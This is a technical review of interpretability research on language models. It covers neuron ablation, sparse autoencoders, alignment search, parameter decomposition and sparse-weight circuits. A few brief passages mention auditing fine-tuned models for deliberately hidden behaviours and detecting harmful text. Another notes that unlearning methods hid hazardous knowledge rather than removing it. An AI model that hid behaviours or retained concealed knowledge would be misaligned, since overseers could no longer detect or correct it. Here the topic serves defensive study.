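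A fixed limit on the loss may not be equally strict for small and large models. A large model usually has a lower loss, so 2.9 percent of it is a smaller absolute change, which makes the limit stricter. But the limit may also be too lenient for large models. Bushnaq argued in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, though not about these studies, that the same change in output probably reflects the loss of far more internal structure in a more capable model. Bushnaq suggested that if 95 percent of GPT-4's circuits were destroyed, the remaining 5 percent might still get many of the most common predictions roughly right. A small rise in average loss could therefore hide serious damage to rare abilities.

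In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert's neurons can look selective because the router sends that expert mostly one kind of token. In two such models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens by a standard clustering method instead of by the router's choices, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore came from how the router had sorted the tokens. But inneratom-ai has not repeated this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the router's choice depends much less on which token it receives, so the same may not be true there.

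They have promised a further study that will label neurons and test Cammarata's 90 percent estimate directly. An outside check would be valuable because Cammarata and the other researchers on the Qwen3.6 study work for Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

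### Whether the results hold on unusual text

Another objection is that the researchers studied the neurons on familiar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that people want to interpret language models largely to anticipate surprising and harmful behaviour. Success on familiar text is weak evidence that a description will work in the unusual situations where such behaviour occurs. As a simple test, the post suggests checking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does.

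It lists several kinds of text for further tests:

- new patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself;
- random strings of words;
- rare tokens and sequences known to make models behave strangely;
- system prompts and other documents to which developers give special emphasis in training;
- malicious prompts and attempts to get around a model's safeguards.

BERT gives the objection some support, because its neurons seemed to mean something different in each collection of text. The Qwen3.6 study partly answers the objection, since it used a very large collection and also used the descriptions to help produce texts outside that collection's range. But a text written to fit a neuron's description only tests whether the neuron responds to what the description covers, so the neuron might also respond to something else, such as a strange token that nobody thought to include.

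Compensation between two neurons may also work on familiar text but fail on unusual text, as the co-adaptation account predicts. Someone who labelled both neurons correctly on ordinary text would not know when one would stop correcting the other.

### What a neuron's output means

Shone and Dunlap, at Anthropic, concentrated on what a neuron adds to the residual stream. To read its output vector as words, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced in July. For a vector v at layer i, and leaving aside the final normalisation, it works roughly as follows:

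J_i = average of ∂r_L/∂r_i

word scores = (J_i v) W_U

The matrix J_i describes how a small change in the residual stream at layer i typically changes the final vector r_L, and W_U turns that change into token scores.

Applying W_U directly to v is simpler but shows only the neuron's direct effect. The J-lens also includes how later layers typically respond. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the score for "John" and a later neuron usually responds by subtracting 0.3. The direct method gives 1 and the J-lens gives 0.7. A J-lens reading therefore depends on other neurons, although it does not separate their contributions.

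It is also an average, so it can miss unusual responses. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that very noisy slopes at some positions in the text distort the average. Their improved version groups similar activations and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. This supports the view that neurons are clearer than they appear from the texts that activate them. But a vector that corresponds to no nameable concept would not count as two unrelated concepts either, so the figure does not mean that 99 percent of neurons are understood.

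They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Earlier researchers had worried that each layer might represent concepts differently, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. If the meanings are stable, it is easier to recognise when a late neuron subtracts what an early one added. Neither result shows how much later neurons would compensate for an ablated one.

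### How a code can be distributed and readable

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. This weakens another argument against studying single neurons, which is that models spread each fact across many of them.

A simple example shows how both can be true. Suppose three neurons represent Texas and two represent state capitals, and each adds 1 to the score of every city that fits. Now give some of the Texas neurons the effect of California neurons:

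| | Austin | Houston | Sacramento |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| One Texas neuron changed | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Two Texas neurons changed | 3 | 1 | 4 |

No single neuron stores the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. Changing one neuron leaves Austin as the top answer, and making the model say Sacramento requires changing two. Yet every neuron has a clear label, and the labels together explain the answer. The fact is distributed across neurons whose contributions add up to the answer, and we can still read it because each contribution has its own meaning.

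Other distributed codes cannot be read this way. In the 1986 network that linked words to meanings, each middle unit could respond to an arbitrary set of words, so the units' roles would look meaningless even to someone who knew how the network combined them.

The example also works without compensation. When one Texas neuron changes, the other four keep adding exactly what they added before. In a real model, a fact might survive small changes because the other neurons keep contributing as before, because several neurons carry the same information, or because later neurons respond to the loss. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases by counting the neurons they have to change. They would have to record how the other neurons' contributions change after each intervention, as Ahmad and colleagues did with true and false statements.

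### Using neurons to detect and change behaviour

In their companion study, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons are useful in practice. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, without training anything new. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering a model's behaviour with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering it with trained methods.

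An auditor also used neurons to help find behaviours that researchers had hidden in fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning seemed to reuse functions that neurons had acquired in pretraining, so neuron labels from the original model can be a useful starting point for studying the fine-tuned one.

Shone and Dunlap tested "unlearning" methods, which are meant to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

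## Whether groups of neurons make better units of explanation

Researchers who doubted that single neurons could explain a network have tried other units, including directions that combine many neurons, pieces of weight matrices, and neurons in networks trained to have few connections. These units may have clearer meanings than ordinary neurons, but if they also correct, cancel or replace one another, describing one alone can mislead in the same ways.

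### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Kapelko used to find features, rewrites a vector x of activations from one place in a network as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b)

x̂ = z_1·d_1 + z_2·d_2 + … + z_D·d_D

Each learned feature i has a direction d_i, which stays fixed after training, and an activation z_i, which depends on the input. The dictionary has more features than x has dimensions, but most activations are 0 on any one input. In the standard version, training minimises

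‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ z_i

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) says "creates explicit competition" between features.

The purpose is to undo superposition, but the features share one reconstruction error, much as neurons share the network's error. What each feature learns therefore depends on the others. *A is for Absorption* (2024) demonstrates this with concepts that imply one another. Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" as two directions at right angles, and adds both whenever the text mentions a dog. With directions of length 1, the autoencoder can reconstruct a dog in two ways:

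| | Activation of "animal" feature | Activation of "dog" feature | Penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate features | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| "Dog" absorbs "animal" | 0 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

In the second case, the "dog" feature points halfway between the two concepts and reconstructs both. Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so training favours the second because its penalty is lower. The "animal" feature then does not activate on dogs, even though the network itself may represent "animal" consistently. Removing the "dog" feature also removes the information that a dog is an animal.

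The features also change with the size of the dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) cites a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that a larger dictionary splits into three, for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. When the researchers trained a second autoencoder on the directions of a large dictionary, it split them into parts resembling the features of smaller dictionaries. According to *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), only a third of the features in a dictionary twice as large represent new concepts. The random starting point of training changes the features too, and *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that larger dictionaries overlap less from one training run to the next.

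*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning cannot avoid splitting concepts that form a hierarchy. If so, a split is not evidence that the network lacks the general concept.

Autoencoders also lose information. When researchers replaced one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million features, the model performed only as well as if it had been trained with 10 percent of the compute. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues quote this figure in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) for comparison with their own method.

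A transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, predicts an MLP block's output from its input. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that many of the features that transcoders learn were imperfect copies of single neurons. The other features did not help explain the model's behaviour on particular inputs, and they were less likely to reappear in a second training run. This agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that circuits of autoencoder features were no sparser than circuits of neurons.

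### Removing learned features

McGrath and colleagues asked in 2023 whether features show the same self-repair as layers. Removing features often does little harm. In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), researchers removed fifteen features for particular names from GPT-2 at once, and the model still chose the right name on 98 percent of prompts. *Many Are My Names* (2026) reports that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour known to be tied to it, so its researchers strengthened features instead.

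Some other groups of features have a large effect on accuracy. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) describes nine features whose joint removal cut accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 percent. Removing other sets of nine features that were just as active left accuracy at 93.6 percent on average. With a different autoencoder and task, removing the selected features lowered accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points.

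As with neurons, removing a feature without harm does not show that another feature took over. These experiments leave the other features' contributions at that point in the network unchanged, so only later layers could respond. The autoencoder can also create duplicates by splitting one direction into features that respond in different contexts. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) calls this sharding and describes two features with similar directions that fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together.

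Ahmad and colleagues come closest to answering McGrath and colleagues' question. They found straight-line responses in both single neurons and singular directions, which are patterns in a weight matrix that can combine many neurons. Switching from neurons to directions therefore doesn't remove this kind of response.

In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) measured how much the effects of features depend on one another. For each prompt, they took the 16 most active features at one layer, removed random subsets, and recorded a score for the model's behaviour. They then fitted an additive model of the score, in which each feature contributes a fixed amount, and calculated the share of the variance it failed to explain.

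For the redundant pair from the earlier discussion of ablation, the score is 0 with neither unit and 1 with either or both. The best additive fit predicts 0.25 with neither, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, so it is always wrong by 0.25. The squared error is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so one third of the variance is unexplained. A complementary pair also gives one third, so the measure detects dependence but does not distinguish units that can replace each other from units that require each other.

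The typical unexplained share was above zero in all 57 combinations of model, layer and task, though often small. For subject-verb agreement in Mistral-7B, it was 2.2 percent. When Ma and colleagues randomly rotated the 16 directions within the space they span, the share rose to 12 percent, and the learned features did better than rotated ones in all 18 comparisons. Autoencoder features therefore act more independently than arbitrary directions, but these comparisons do not show that the features act more independently than neurons.

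Interactions mattered more when Ma and colleagues combined features to steer a model on a difficult knowledge test. The additive model's ranking of the combinations correlated at 0.59 with their actual effects. Adding a term for each pair of features raised the correlation to 0.78.

### Directions found by swapping

Distributed alignment search looks for a direction that carries one chosen concept. It uses pairs of inputs that differ in the concept, such as a positive and a negative film review, called the base and the source. Researchers then:

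1. run the network on both inputs and record its states h_base and h_source at the same place;
2. choose a direction d of length 1 and give the base state the source's value along d, leaving everything at right angles to d unchanged;
3. run the rest of the network and see whether the answer changes to the one for the source;
4. adjust d by gradient descent to make this succeed more often, and test the result on new pairs.

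The state after the swap is

h_new = h_base + (d · (h_source − h_base)) d

The direction can involve every neuron in a layer, so the method could find a concept that no single neuron represents. But Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed through a pathway the network does not normally use. Their example has three hidden neurons, which we can write as

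h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

y = 2·h2 + h3

Only h3 carries x to the output. The neuron h1 varies with x but has no effect on y, while h2 affects y but is dormant, since it is always 0. Now let d point equally along h1 and h2:

| | h1 | h2 | h3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, x = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Source, x = 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Base after the swap | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The swap produces the source's answer without changing h3. It uses the difference in h1 to push h2 to a value it never has in normal use. To detect this, Makelov and colleagues suggest removing the part of d that cannot affect the output, here h1, and swapping again. That leaves only h2, which is 0 for both inputs, so the effect disappears.

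Wu and colleagues disputed this interpretation in a reply. They argued that sound explanations can also meet the definition of an illusion, and that the cases in real models came from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) offers a check that does not require deciding which pathways are dormant. It compares the effect of changing the state along the learned direction with the effect of copying the entire state from the source, which needs no training. For small changes, the effect on the output is w·Δ, where Δ is the difference between the source state and the state it replaces, and w is the gradient of the output with respect to the state. If Δ is split into perpendicular parts, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an effect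 in the opposite direction.

For example, let Δ = (5, 0), w = (1, 2) and d = (0.8, 0.6). The swap along d changes the state by (3.2, 2.4), which has an effect of 3.2 + 4.8 = 8. The remaining change, (1.8, −2.4), has an effect of −3, so copying the whole state has an effect of only 5. The swap along the learned direction has a larger effect because it changes the second coordinate, where the two inputs do not differ.

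This happens in language models such as Qwen2.5-0.5B, where a direction learned from film reviews changed the answer three times as much as copying the whole state just before the output did. The usual training objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so training tends to find directions whose effects the rest of the state would normally reduce. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the whole state's effect instead, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models.

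Inside the network, the usual objective also found directions that changed the answer when swapped, even at places where copying the whole state had no significant effect. These swaps worked mostly by changing where later layers attended. A successful swap is therefore good evidence that a direction can control an answer, but weaker evidence that the network normally uses that direction to produce it.

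### Pieces of weight matrices

Parameter decomposition divides the weights that do the computing instead of the activations they produce. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an early version, and Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, made it cheaper. VPD, the 2026 method that Linsefors used as evidence against superposition in neurons, writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

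W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c measures how far its input points along v_c and outputs u_c scaled by that amount. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, and one piece can span several attention heads.

For every token, a second network gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1. VPD then multiplies the piece by some number between g and 1, so a piece with an importance of 1 stays intact and one with an importance of 0 can be partly or completely removed. Training lowers the importances as far as possible while keeping the model's output the same for every permitted choice of multipliers. There are too many choices to test them all, so VPD draws some at random and searches for others that change the output most.

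Suppose piece A adds 1 to a score and piece B subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests removing all the "unimportant" pieces at once could leave both out of its explanation. VPD addresses this interdependence by also testing the removal of A without B. That changes the score, so VPD has to count both as important.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD found about 10,000 active pieces, and an average of 205 mattered for any one token. The pieces didn't keep splitting as sparse autoencoder features do. When the researchers varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original number, the model used between 6,500 and 7,000 of them each time.

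The decomposition is still incomplete. Keeping only pieces with an importance above zero raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about the same as the original model's loss after 12 percent of its training. With random amounts of the unimportant pieces left in, the loss was 2.84, equivalent to 27 percent of the original model's training.

A more intensive search for harmful combinations found much larger effects. After 20 search steps, removing supposedly unimportant pieces changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. After 160 steps, the divergence was 25.3. Each of these pieces is dispensable on its own for a given token, but removing some combinations of them severely disrupts the model's predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every such attack, because a search can add up many accidental effects that would never matter in practice.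 They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

Some pieces also seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether their input was positive or negative. The two poles of a gated neuron raise the same difficulty.

### Interference between clear units

Interference weights are the misleading connections, described earlier, that can link even clear units. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, studied them in a toy model, and Turner and colleagues at Anthropic followed in August 2026 with a trained transformer. It had one layer, 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP neurons with 4,096 transcoder features and multiplied the model's matrices together to obtain the direct connection between every pair of units. The connection from token i to the score of token j, for example, is

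w_ij = e_i · u_j

where e_i is the vector that token i writes to the residual stream and u_j is the vector that scores token j. The result was about 331 million connections, all of which pass through a stream with only 256 dimensions.

The researchers judged each connection by two measures. Its helpfulness is the average rise in the model's loss when they remove it, so a harmful connection has a negative value. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much it changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. For a connection of strength w to one token's score, this is

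½ · w² · E[s² · p(1 − p)]

where s is the activation of the unit at the start of the connection and p is the probability the model gives to that token.

When completing "ACETYLCHOLINE", the model has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, but it does little damage because other parts of the model outweigh it. For example, with s = 1, a connection of strength 4 to a token with a probability of only 0.0001 would have an effectiveness of about 0.0008. A connection of strength 1 to a token with a probability of 0.5 would have an effectiveness of 0.125, over 150 times as much. Someone who read only the strongest connections would pick out the wrong one, which is unimportant because of the other connections.

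Connections can also cancel each other out. The largest positive direct inputs to one feature, which responded to new lines in computer code, came from positions in the text. A second set of position inputs, arriving through attention, almost exactly offset the first. The feature therefore hardly depended on position, although it would have seemed to from either set of connections alone.

When Turner and colleagues removed the least effective 70 percent of connections, the loss rose by only 0.01. Removing 85 percent raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but nearly half of a random sample were also helpful on average. The researchers estimate that preserving 90 percent of the total benefit would take about 8 million connections, which is 2.4 percent of the total but nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model. They suspect that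 a different set of units would allow a simpler description, but removing interference from this set did not make the description simpler.

### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train models in which each neuron connects to only a few others. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

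They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they fixed as many neurons and other units as possible at their average activations while keeping the task's loss low. The remaining circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing these circuits severely hurt performance on the tasks, so the rest of the network could not make up for them.

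The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and the second to copy its type. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them.

Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes. It did, and ordinary models of similar capability made the same mistakes.

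Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed size, making the weights sparser worsened the model's predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits. However, Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models.

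Small circuits can also misrepresent the model they come from. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits were smaller. But the same pruning method found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the model had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 units were enough for over 95 percent accuracy, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun.

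Units could change roles when the other units they worked with were pruned away. One was positive on male names in the full model but negative on female names in the pruned one. In another test, Drori pruned a model using only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using the wrong name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many circuits did this and failed when both people had the same gender, although the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent in those cases.

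Part of the problem was normalisation, which magnifies what remains after pruning, as it does after an ablation. A few units can therefore appear sufficient when the full model relies on many. Holding the normalisation divisors at their original values led to much larger circuits, which generalised better in one model but worse in another. Drori also used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits than the mean ablation that Gao and colleagues had used, but later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful.

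One of the developers of parameter decomposition commented on Drori's post that pruning can remove important units whose effects happen to cancel, leaving a small circuit that gives the right answer for the wrong reason. The commenter suspected, but had not checked, that this might also affect recent work on circuits of neurons. One could test for this by removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of the units outside a circuit, as VPD does with its pieces.
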